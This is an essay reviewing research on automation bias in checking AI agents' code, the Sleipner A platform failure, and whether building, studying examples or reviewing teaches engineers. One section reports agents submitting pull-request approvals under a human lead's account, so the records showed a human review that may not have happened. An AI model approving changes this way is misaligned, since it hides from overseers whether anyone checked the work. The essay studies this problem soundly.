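Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Spinellis distinguishes two forms. People may accept a wrong suggestion, such as a needless duplicate of an existing routine, or they may fail to notice something the machine left out, such as a missing test. The lost update is an example of the second, because every line the agent wrote does what it appears to do. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) separates automation bias from complacency, in which people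 monitoring a system become less watchful.

Dissanayake and colleagues saw hints of complacency within a single session. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so one or two unusually careless participants could account for much of the gap.

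*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the first half of 2025, which counts against a general drift towards leniency. Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since all of them received updates that year. Their main argument against this is that comments fell as approvals rose, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study has no independent measure of the code's quality, so both explanations remain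 open.

Programmers' accounts of their own habits suggest that reading code carefully helps them catch bugs. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported accepting such code less often. But careful readers may also be better programmers, or may remember fewer of their mistakes, and either could explain some of the difference.

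### Sleipner A

Structural engineers handed much of their calculation to computers decades ago. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger as its builders lowered it into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the loss came to about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of tall hollow cylinders. Where three of them met, their walls enclosed a narrow shaft that was open to the sea, and the water in the shaft pressed outwards on those walls. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite element program, which divides a structure into many small pieces and analyses each one. Around the shafts the pieces were too coarse and too distorted, so the program underestimated the shear stress, which pushes one part of a wall to slide past the next, by 47%. As a result, the designers made the walls too weak. The Norwegian research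 institute SINTEF investigated the loss. A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted that a wall would fail under 62 metres of water, close to the 65 metres at which it actually failed.

Nobody who checked the design caught the error, although a few lines of arithmetic would have raised the alarm. Water 65 metres deep presses with about 0.65 meganewtons on every square metre, roughly the weight of 65 tonnes. Take a strip of wall one metre high that spans 4 metres between its supports (a round figure for illustration). The load on the strip is

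0.65 × 4 = 2.6 meganewtons

and since the two ends share it equally, each must resist 1.3. This follows from the balance of forces alone, however stiff the concrete is and however the program divides it up. A program that was 47% too low would have reported about 0.7, and an engineer comparing the two numbers would have seen that something was badly wrong.

Any structural engineering graduate can do that calculation. The hard part was suspecting that particular wall, in a structure with many walls and a thick set of computer results that looked complete. The checkers failed at prediction, the step of a review where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also failed most often. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because Norwegian Contractors, which built the platform, had already built a series of similar ones. Its experience may even have made the design look routine.

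### What an approval leaves out

The checkers at Sleipner at least knew which numbers they had accepted, but with agents it can be unclear whether anyone accepted anything. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers building software that analyses loan documents. From 3 October 2026, the company enforced a rule that a change could be merged into the main version of the product only if it had passed an automated check and an account other than the author's had approved it. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes, excluding automatic updates, and all of them met the rule.

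For 71 of the 263 changes, the only valid approval came from Manji's own account, and an agent had submitted it. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of agent work. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by the technical lead, so an auditor reading the history would see one person checking another's work. Some of the approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others he had left to agents with instructions to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so the approvals don't show whether anybody looked at the changes.

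Engineers' accounts had approved the other 192, and Manji asked the two engineers what their approvals meant. One explained that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided. This engineer wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two changes, each on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub doesn't support conditional approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

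Both engineers found their reviews useful when they tested a change instead of only reading it. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the official run had passed by luck. The other found that review mattered when testing a change "against something outside the diff, like boundary values", and added little when it meant reading the diff alone. Both engineers work at the same small company and report to the study's author, but their answers fit the laboratory results, where general checks found almost nothing and specific ones found most of the faults. The answers also suggest that readers can infer little from the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted at a much larger company.

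### Whether building is what makes a good reviewer

The case that reviewers need expertise is fairly strong. Someone who lacks a particular piece of knowledge cannot see the faults in these examples, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment the better programmers found more of them. The experiment compared existing groups, though, so it cannot show that building gave the better programmers this ability. Advanced programmers have written more code than beginners, but they have also read, studied and reviewed more, and some may have been good at finding faults from the start.

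A reviewer could learn everything needed to catch these faults without producing a single design, so the faults do not show that reviewers need experience of building. Database textbooks cover lost updates. Someone who operates the billing system, or reads its documentation, can know that several copies run at once. Interest rate conventions come from finance, and a maintenance planner who has never written a program would know that either limit triggers a service. A first course on structures teaches the Sleipner arithmetic.

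Books less reliably teach an engineer to think of the right fact at the right moment. An engineer who once spent two days tracing money that went missing because of a lost update is likely to feel uneasy when she sees a program read a number and then store it. This is probably the best argument for building. But the unease comes from having met the failure, and people also meet failures by investigating accidents or by being shown what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before they did the other three. The share of hidden faults they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, so the gain came from better-aimed checks. Some of it may be due to familiarity with the tasks, or to suspecting a trap, as one participant admitted. Still, no participant built anything by hand between the two sets.

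Building does help in one direct way, because reviewers use it to check work. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners said they more often rewrote part of the code themselves to verify complicated logic in an AI-written change than in a human-written one. They also relied more on their own reasoning. For AI-written changes, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve, compared with 29% for human-written ones. A reviewer who can't write the code can't check it this way, just as someone who can't do the sum could not have caught the Sleipner error with a calculator. This argues for being able to build on a small scale, which takes much less than a career of building full products.

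An experiment would answer the question if it randomly assigned beginners to equal hours of building, reviewing, or studying explained examples, and then gave them all the same unfamiliar designs with hidden faults. None of these studies of reviewers did that.

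## How people learn by building, by studying examples and by reviewing

Educational psychologists have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly with students learning mathematics, statistics or how to find faults in simple circuits. They have good evidence that people learn by producing answers themselves, but also that beginners often learn more by studying someone else's answers. Whether building develops expertise therefore depends a lot on how much the learner already knows.

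### Producing the answer yourself

The simplest evidence comes from memory experiments. In an example from *Learning how to learn* (2007), people who work out the word "banana" from the fragment b–n–n– recall it better on a later test than people who read the whole word. Psychologists call this the generation effect. *The generation effect* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007) combined 86 studies and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the material does better on the test than about 66% of the people who only read it.

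Generation is one of several "desirable difficulties", the psychologist Robert Bjork's term for conditions that make practice slower or harder but improve what people remember later. Another is spreading practice over several sessions. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found that this has a small to medium benefit in mathematics. A third is testing oneself instead of rereading, and *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) calls a test a "potent learning event". An engineer who writes the billing change by hand has to recall how the database stores a balance and decide what should happen first, which is the sort of effort that strengthens memory. An agent that writes the change for her removes that effort, along with the less obviously worthwhile effort of recalling the exact spelling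 of a dozen commands.

Remembering words is a long way from designing a billing system. Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, studied something closer to ordinary learning, an online introduction to psychology with video lectures, pages of text, and interactive exercises that gave hints and immediate feedback. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam, and 939 of those had signed up for the exercises. The researchers used the course's logs to count what each student had watched, read and done. They then fitted a model of how these activities affected quiz scores, adjusting for a test at the start of the course. One standard deviation more exercises went with quiz scores 0.44 standard deviations higher. The same increase in videos or reading went with only about 0.065, so the ratio is

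0.44 / 0.065 ≈ 6.8

Students spent less time on the exercises (21.6 hours on average) than on reading (25.0), so extra time does not explain the gap. But students chose how many exercises to do, and keen students may both do more of them and learn more for other reasons. The quiz questions also came from the same project as the exercises, which favours students who had practised on it.

The advantage of doing exercises was much less clear on the final exam, which the lecturer wrote separately. Of students who did many exercises but watched few videos, 16% scored in the top quarter, compared with 15% of those who watched many videos but did few exercises and 31% of those who did plenty of both. *The Doer Effect at Scale* extends the work on learning by doing to 18,546 students in seven courses, but it is published on the website of VitalSource, which sells online course materials.

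"Doing" in these courses meant answering questions and finding out at once whether the answers were right, and the students didn't build anything. A reviewer who has to commit to a judgment and then learns whether it was correct is doing something quite similar. The results are good evidence that people learn more from active practice than from watching, but they don't show that people learn more from building than from reviewing.

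Better evidence for building comes from research on people's own mistakes. In experiments on "productive failure", students attempt a problem before being taught the method, usually get it wrong, and then receive the lesson. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021), in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples*, report some indications that first studying other students' failed attempts also helps students learn from the lesson, but not as much as failing themselves. However, the students in these experiments got a lesson soon after failing, while an engineer whose design fails may have to work out the reason alone.

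Building also teaches things that nobody set out to learn, which Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) call incidental learning in *Agents That Teach*. A developer looking for the cause of an error used to search for answers, read explanations, compare possible fixes and then write one she could justify. Along the way, she picked up unfamiliar tools and the reasons behind design choices. An engineer tracing money lost from customers' balances might discover that a nightly report reads the same balances, or that a colleague chose the database settings to satisfy an auditor. Textbooks don't contain such facts because they are specific to one company. If the engineer instead pastes the error into an agent and gets a working fix in seconds, she learns none of them. Mehra and colleagues argue this from plausibility and did not measure what developers learn from searching. Much searching also teaches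 nothing, as when an engineer spends a day tracking down a mistyped setting.

### Studying somebody else's answer

A worked example shows a problem, the steps of its solution and the answer. Since the 1980s the psychologist John Sweller and others have found that beginners who study worked examples often do better on later tests than beginners who solve the same problems unaided. They argue that this is because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner facing an unfamiliar problem uses up that capacity trying things and comparing the results with the goal. She may reach the answer without noticing the pattern that would help her with the next problem. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d adjusted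 slightly for small samples.

Studying examples can also teach beginners to find faults. Van Gog, Kester and Paas (2011), in *Effects of worked examples, example-problem, and problem-example pairs on novices' learning*, taught secondary school students to diagnose faults in electrical circuits through four training tasks. Students who only studied examples, without diagnosing any faults themselves during training, did as well as students who studied an example before each problem they solved. Both groups did better than students who only solved problems or who tried each problem before studying an example.

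Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, show how the benefit of worked examples depends on what the learner already knows. They analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 115 university students to two groups. Both groups had 45 minutes to study a family of statistical methods and decide, with written reasons, how to analyse six invented research projects. One group also saw each solution worked out in three steps: identifying the variables, choosing an analysis and stating its assumptions. The other group saw only the project descriptions. All the students took a 26-point test before and after. The table gives the extra points that the examples group gained, at three levels of prior knowledge.

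| Score before training | Extra gain from worked examples | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (low for this group) | +1.42 | 0.27 to 2.57 |
| 4.3 (average) | +0.50 | −0.32 to 1.32 |
| 7.0 (high for this group) | −0.41 | −1.60 to 0.78 |

The three estimates lie on a straight line:

extra gain ≈ 0.50 − 0.34 × (score before training − 4.29)

This reaches zero at a score of about 5.8, so on this estimate the examples stopped helping students who already knew about a fifth of the material. Researchers call this pattern the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews such experiments going back to the mid-1990s. The usual explanation is that people who already know how to do something waste effort reconciling the guidance with what they know.

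The negative figure in the last row could easily be due to chance, and a student with 7 points out of 26 is not an expert, so Bichler and colleagues have shown that the benefit disappears but not that it reverses. The students who solved problems also never saw the answers, whereas an engineer who builds something usually finds out whether it runs, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of studying examples.

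The generation effect favours producing an answer, while the worked-example effect favours reading one. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, suggest that which works better depends on how many parts of the material a learner has to consider together. Generating helps with simple material, such as a single word or the name of a command. Examples help when the parts make sense only in combination, as in the lost update, where the learner has to follow two copies of the program and a stored balance at the same time. Complexity also depends on the learner, since a senior engineer may see the lost update as one familiar pattern. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016) tested complexity and expertise together on high school students learning trigonometry, and novices did better with more guidance on an immediate test.

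It is uncertain how soon the benefit would fade in engineering. In *Effects of studying sequences*, van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008) found signs that explaining the reasoning behind each step of circuit fault-finding helped learners at first but soon became redundant. But according to *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, advanced learners still benefit from examples in less structured subjects, such as legal and clinical cases, possibly because those skills take longer to acquire. A large design job has many acceptable solutions, which makes it more like a clinical case than algebra. However, the statistics problems that Bichler and colleagues used were also loosely structured, and the benefit disappeared quickly there.

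### Why a pull request is a poor worked example

People learn from an example partly by explaining to themselves why each step follows, which researchers call self-explanation. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, students given worked examples wrote somewhat better justifications (15.9 points out of 54, against 13.6). For a student of average knowledge, the better justifications accounted for an estimated 0.43 extra points gained on the test. An earlier study with the same method and 74 students found no such link, and Barbieri and colleagues found that examples helped less in studies that added prompts to self-explain. People who explain things to themselves may learn more, but instructions to do so may often fail to produce good explanations.

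Learners can also glance at an example without studying it. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* describes how following each example with a similar problem gives learners a reason to study it. Students learned more when they alternated between examples and problems than when they studied six examples in a row and then solved six problems.

An agent's pull request lacks most of what makes a worked example useful. It contains the finished change, usually without the steps that led to it or the alternatives the agent discarded. A teacher checks a worked example and picks it to suit the student, but a pull request may be wrong or far too hard for its reader. The reader also goes on to approve another pull request instead of solving a similar problem. An engineer can make up for some of this by asking the agent to explain its choices and then trying to predict the next change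 before reading it. But the explanation may be incomplete, and in Kaufman and Murali's experiment incomplete explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Reviewing as practice

The closest research to learning by reviewing uses faulty examples, in which students study a solution that contains a mistake. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 42 papers that compared faulty examples with correct ones or with solving problems. Students who studied faulty examples did slightly better on average (g = 0.136), which puts the average student in that group above about 55% of the comparison group. The effect is weak, but it counts against the idea that judging bad work is much worse practice than doing the work. Students learned more from faulty examples when they were given an explanation of the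 error or prompted to explain it themselves. Barbieri and colleagues, who looked only at mathematics, found larger benefits in studies that used correct examples alone.

Stark, Kopp and Fischer studied 153 medical students who were learning to diagnose patients from worked cases. They varied whether the cases contained errors, and whether students got detailed feedback or only the correct result. Students' ability to diagnose improved most when they got faulty cases with detailed feedback. The results did not depend on how long the students spent or how much they already knew. There were also signs of a lasting benefit when 52 of them later took a regular course test alongside 145 students who had not taken part.

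Feedback of that kind is scarce in real code review. A programmer who makes a mistake while building often finds out within seconds, because the program crashes or a test fails, whereas a reviewer who misses a fault may find out months later, after someone else has fixed it, or never. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved sharply after the researchers showed them which faults they had missed, but few companies track the faults their reviewers miss. Reviewing might well be a good way to learn in teams that do, and a much poorer one elsewhere.

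Beginners also struggle to learn from faults, because they must know the correct steps well enough to recognise the wrong one. In some experiments, only students with more prior knowledge benefited from faulty examples. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that students' reviews of each other's code are often superficial, because students lack the experience to give useful feedback and dislike criticising their peers. The researchers added an AI reviewer to a master's course in which teams of five built software for real clients. It checked the code against a list of common defects but did not supply corrected code.

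The researchers followed 80 students in 2023 and 26 in 2024. In both years, students added new code after about a third of the AI reviews (32% and 33%). They would have made some of those additions anyway, and the researchers did not test whether anyone became a better programmer or reviewer. The students were also getting feedback on code they had written themselves, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who only review.

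### How many projects make up for not building

Engineers who think agents speed up learning often point to volume. An engineer who directs agents takes part in more projects, so she sees more designs succeed and fail. A small model shows what this argument requires. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented unless stated otherwise. Suppose that building one project teaches an engineer one unit. In the same time an agent lets her take part in k projects, and each teaches her a fraction r of what building it would have taught. Supervising then teaches more than building if

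k × r > 1

With three times as many projects (k = 3) and r = 0.25, she learns 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 units, a quarter less than by building. With r = 0.4, she learns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units, a fifth more than by building. She learns the same amount either way when r is one third.

A k of three is optimistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 2.1, which would put the break-even r at 0.48. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI tools raised the number of projects developers worked on by a factor of 1.5, which would put the break-even r at 0.67.

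Nobody has measured r. If supervising were as passive as watching videos, the ratio in Koedinger and colleagues' results would put r at about 0.15, and the engineer would need nearly seven times as many projects to break even. This comparison is crude because their figures describe differences between students, not between projects. For a beginner studying a correct, well-explained solution, r could be above 1.

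The model treats r as fixed, but an engineer who takes on more projects has less attention for each. Suppose her hours stay the same and she learns in proportion to the time she spends. Let q be what an hour of supervising teaches, compared with an hour of building. Each project now gets 1/k of her time, so r = q/k, and

k × r = k × (q/k) = q

On these assumptions the number of projects cancels out, so in the optimistic case above, with k × r = 1.2, the engineer would have to learn 20% more from an hour of supervising than from an hour of building. This is possible, because building includes hours of routine work from which she learns very little, and an agent might leave her with the instructive parts. But her gain would then come from better use of her hours, not from doing more projects.

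Returns also diminish when projects are alike. If she supervises three similar projects and learns half as much from each as from the one before, then with r = 0.4 she learns 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.7 units, which is less than she would learn from building one. Supervising more projects helps more when they differ, especially with rare faults. If a certain kind of fault occurs in one project in 20, an engineer who builds 10 projects has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of encountering it at least once. If she supervises 30 instead, the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. But she learns from a fault only if she notices it. If she notices 39% of them, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found and repaired planted faults, her chance of noticing at least one is about 45%. That is only slightly higher than the builder's 40%, assuming a builder always notices the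 fault.

Measuring learning in one kind of unit is the most serious simplification. Building probably teaches engineers how to break a problem into parts and how a system behaves under unusual conditions. Supervising may teach them to write clear requirements, compare several designs and notice what is missing. An engineer could learn more overall by supervising and still lack an ability she needs to check a difficult change, such as writing a small version of it herself.

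### What to expect of a beginner and of an expert

A beginner should learn well at first from correct solutions with good explanations, without building much. She should learn much less from reviewing an agent's raw output, because she can't yet recognise many faults and rarely finds out which ones she missed. The advantage of examples may fade early, and after that she needs to solve problems herself. So the claim that building teaches what studying cannot is weakest in her first weeks and strongest once she is a junior engineer who knows the basics, which is when companies used to give her small implementation tasks. Experiments on people learning with AI assistance test part of this prediction directly.

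An expert loses less than a beginner when agents take over routine work, because building another standard feature would have taught her little. She can also learn more from reviewing, because she can explain to herself why a design works and is more likely to understand the evidence of a fault. But she would miss the occasional hard problem that fits no pattern she knows, which she would learn more from solving than from reading the solution. If agents take those problems too, she may stop improving while still reviewing competently. In a field that is new to her, she is a beginner again, and studying an agent's well-explained solution may be the quickest way to start learning.

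## Experiments on learning with AI assistance

Engineers become beginners again when a job requires a tool they have never used. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers in that position. They recruited 52 people who had used Python every week for at least a year but had never tried Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write a complete solution on request. Both groups had the same instructions and could search the web.

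All participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and Trio's main concepts. None of the questions required writing code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

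The participants with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect size was d = 0.738, which puts the average person who coded by hand above about 77% of the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010). The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. With 26 people in each group, the standard error of d is about

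√(2/26 + 0.738²/(2 × 52)) ≈ 0.29

so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2, which is small, to about 1.3, which is very large.

The AI group learned less without saving much time. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but many people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the clear time advantage disappeared. In the pilot, AI therefore probably saved time largely by sparing people syntax problems that would have taught them nothing about Trio.

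Errors may explain part of the gap in scores. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a Trio function without making the program wait for it, and people without AI had to work out what was wrong. The groups' quiz scores differed most on finding errors and least on reading code, which both groups had done during the tasks. This fits the research on productive failure, and finding errors is the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison of question types in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

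### Six ways of using the assistant

People in the AI group worked in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of these participants into six patterns.

| What the participants did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
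| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. These averages don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Nobody assigned participants to these patterns, and those who asked good questions may have understood this sort of programming better from the start. The comparison with the group without AI is also unfair, because that group includes careless participants while the top three rows exclude them. With two to seven people in each pattern, one unusual person can change a pattern's average a lot. Anthropic acknowledges that the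 patterns don't show what caused the differences in learning.

The patterns still fit what psychologists know about learning. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so typing code seems to teach little unless people also think it through. The lowest scorers ran into errors but had the assistant deal with them.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) described the participants as "junior engineers", and Anthropic called them "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. Some may have been junior in their jobs, since the years could include study and hobby projects. Even so, the experiment mostly shows what happens when fairly experienced programmers learn a new tool. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but the four least experienced participants are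 too few to show how much AI affects someone in a first job.

Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the main finding went against its commercial interest. The suggestion that people can avoid the harm by using AI thoughtfully fits that interest much better, and it is based on the weakest part of the evidence.

### Agents that write directly into the program

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because an agent needs even less from its user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a small website for a variant of tic-tac-toe with a 5 × 5 board and two moves per turn. Some students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines,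 so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered twelve unannounced questions about their own programs from memory. For example, they had to pick out which functions they had used and say how the page would change if a certain line were different. The agent users did much worse (d above 0.80).

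The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own programs, such as a reset button and a new way to win, all using the chatbot. Agent users did about as well as the others or slightly better, which suggests that their poorer understanding did not hold them back much. Balepur and colleagues think that agent users began with better code but knew it less well, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. When they adjusted for the quality of the first version, chatbot users did better, which supports this explanation. But the adjustment is hard to interpret because the quality of the first version depended on which tool the student had. A chatbot user whose first version matched the agent users' was probably already a stronger programmer.

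Students could also review the agent's edits, which makes this one of the few experiments to touch on learning by reviewing. Seven students accepted changes one file at a time and got 78% of the questions about their code right. Six let changes through by typing their next request and got 62%. The first group had also done better on a web programming test before they started (71% against 60%), so their reviewing habits may explain only part of the difference. They still scored below the average of the students who had to write code themselves.

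Agents also made it harder to tell weak students from strong ones by their websites. Among chatbot users, students who had done better on the first test built better websites. Among agent users, nearly everyone's website was good, but the stronger students still understood theirs better. An employer who judges newcomers by the code they submit would also find it harder to tell them apart.

The students noticed that they understood less with the agent, yet they still preferred it. One chatbot user thought the chatbot was useful for learning but asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the program.

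*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested something closer to reviewing. Its 35 participants, a mix of professional developers, students and university staff, each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. On average, people were 20% faster and found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves. Everyone worked in both ways, so the difference can't be explained by one group having better programmers. The difference is modest, but a single method is easy to reread, and a reviewer can't reread sixty changed files as easily.

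### Two days later

People might also forget at different speeds. A programmer who has just written code by hand has an obvious advantage on a quiz about it, but that advantage could vanish by the end of the week.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 students near the start of a computer science degree had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. Everyone answered ten questions right afterwards and the same ten 48 hours later. Some questions were about programming in general and others were about details of the students' own solutions. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

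| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their code immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Could accurately recall a line 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the submitted code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in quiz scores was about the same after two days (g = 0.77) as immediately (g = 0.71), so the ChatGPT users had learned less and then forgot at a similar rate. Answering the questions once probably helped both groups answer them again, so scores might have fallen further without the first quiz. The students also knew there would be a follow-up. The advantage of hand-coding lasted at least two days in this experiment, though that is short compared with a career.

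Bergh and Vassar's students spent less time on the programs when they had ChatGPT, 16.4 minutes against 24.1. They may therefore have learned less simply because they practised less, and they could have spent the saved minutes on another program. This bears on q, the earlier figure for how much an hour of work with AI teaches compared with an hour of building. If b is the score people would have got without doing the tasks at all, then

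q = [(score with AI − b) / time with AI] ÷ [(score without AI − b) / time without AI]

Neither research team measured b, so the table tries three values.

| Assumed b | q from Shen and Tamkin | q from Bergh and Vassar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| 15% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

In Shen and Tamkin's figures, people learned less per minute with AI for any value of b, so doing more tasks of the same kind would not have made up the difference. Bergh and Vassar's result depends on the value assumed for b. Their students had already taken some programming classes and the quiz included general questions, so b was probably above 15% and q below 1. These are rough calculations from group averages, and they cover chat assistants, not agents that run overnight.

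### Exams at the end of a course

Results from whole courses look less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies of programming published up to December 2025, before any of these experiments appeared. Ten of the studies, with 1,069 students or school pupils, compared exam results after a period of learning with or without AI.

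On average, the learners with AI did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero (g = 0.14, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.47). The average covers both exams that allowed AI, where they scored much higher than the others (g = 0.76), and exams that didn't, where they scored about the same (g = −0.06, interval −0.36 to 0.24).

The studies disagreed widely, far more than chance would explain. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Adding the uncertainty in the average itself, a new course could plausibly have an effect anywhere from about

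0.14 − 1.96 × 0.53 ≈ −0.9  to  0.14 + 1.96 × 0.53 ≈ 1.2

so the pooled figure is nearly useless for predicting what will happen in one particular course or company. The same team found a moderate average gain in productivity (g = 0.33), which also depended heavily on the setting. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and almost nothing in open-source projects, and neither of those last two differed reliably from zero.

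An effect of −0.06 is hard to reconcile with the large losses in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. One reason may be that the contrast between learning with and without AI was weaker in courses. Most of the ten studies did not assign learners at random, and researchers often could not control how much anyone used AI. Teachers may also have designed the AI exercises so that students still had to think. The most important difference is probably that students revise. A student who learned little from an AI-written homework assignment has weeks of lectures, exercises and reading to catch up before the exam, and a strong reason to do so. Engineers usually move on to the next change after approving one they did not understand.

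*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this catching up in a software development course. Students who wrote their code without AI understood it well throughout. The heaviest AI users understood very little of their code around the ninth and tenth classes, but understanding improved in the last two classes at every level of AI use. Some teams improved while cutting back on AI, and others while using it as much as before. Because the students chose how much AI to use, the results can't establish how it affected their skill, but they do show that a gap in understanding can close while a project is still running.

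### Assistants that make the learner think

Some researchers have found that AI help does no harm to beginners, or improves their learning. In an early experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices Codex, an OpenAI code generator, while they practised Python. According to the review *Teaching with AI* (2025), novices scored 1.8 times higher while using Codex. Bergh and Vassar report that these novices did no worse than the others on later tasks without AI, even a week afterwards. The researchers' own paper, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), adds that learners with Codex were more eager to continue programming. That could matter over years, because people who enjoy their first weeks are more likely to keep practising.

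In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025), 27 students completed two assignments, with one group using ChatGPT on the first and the other group using it on the second. On both assignments, the students using ChatGPT wrote better code in less time. On quizzes about the underlying concepts, they did no better than the others on the first topic and somewhat better on the second (p = 0.046). The study is weak evidence because it was small and students chose their own class sections.

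A common proposal, having the AI give hints and withhold the solution, does not guarantee learning. Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students solved a programming task without AI, with a general chatbot, or with a tutor that gave advice but not the answer. Both kinds of AI improved scores on the exercise and reduced frustration, but neither improved how much students learned or how well they understood code. This may be because a student can follow good hints about as passively as she can copy a solution.

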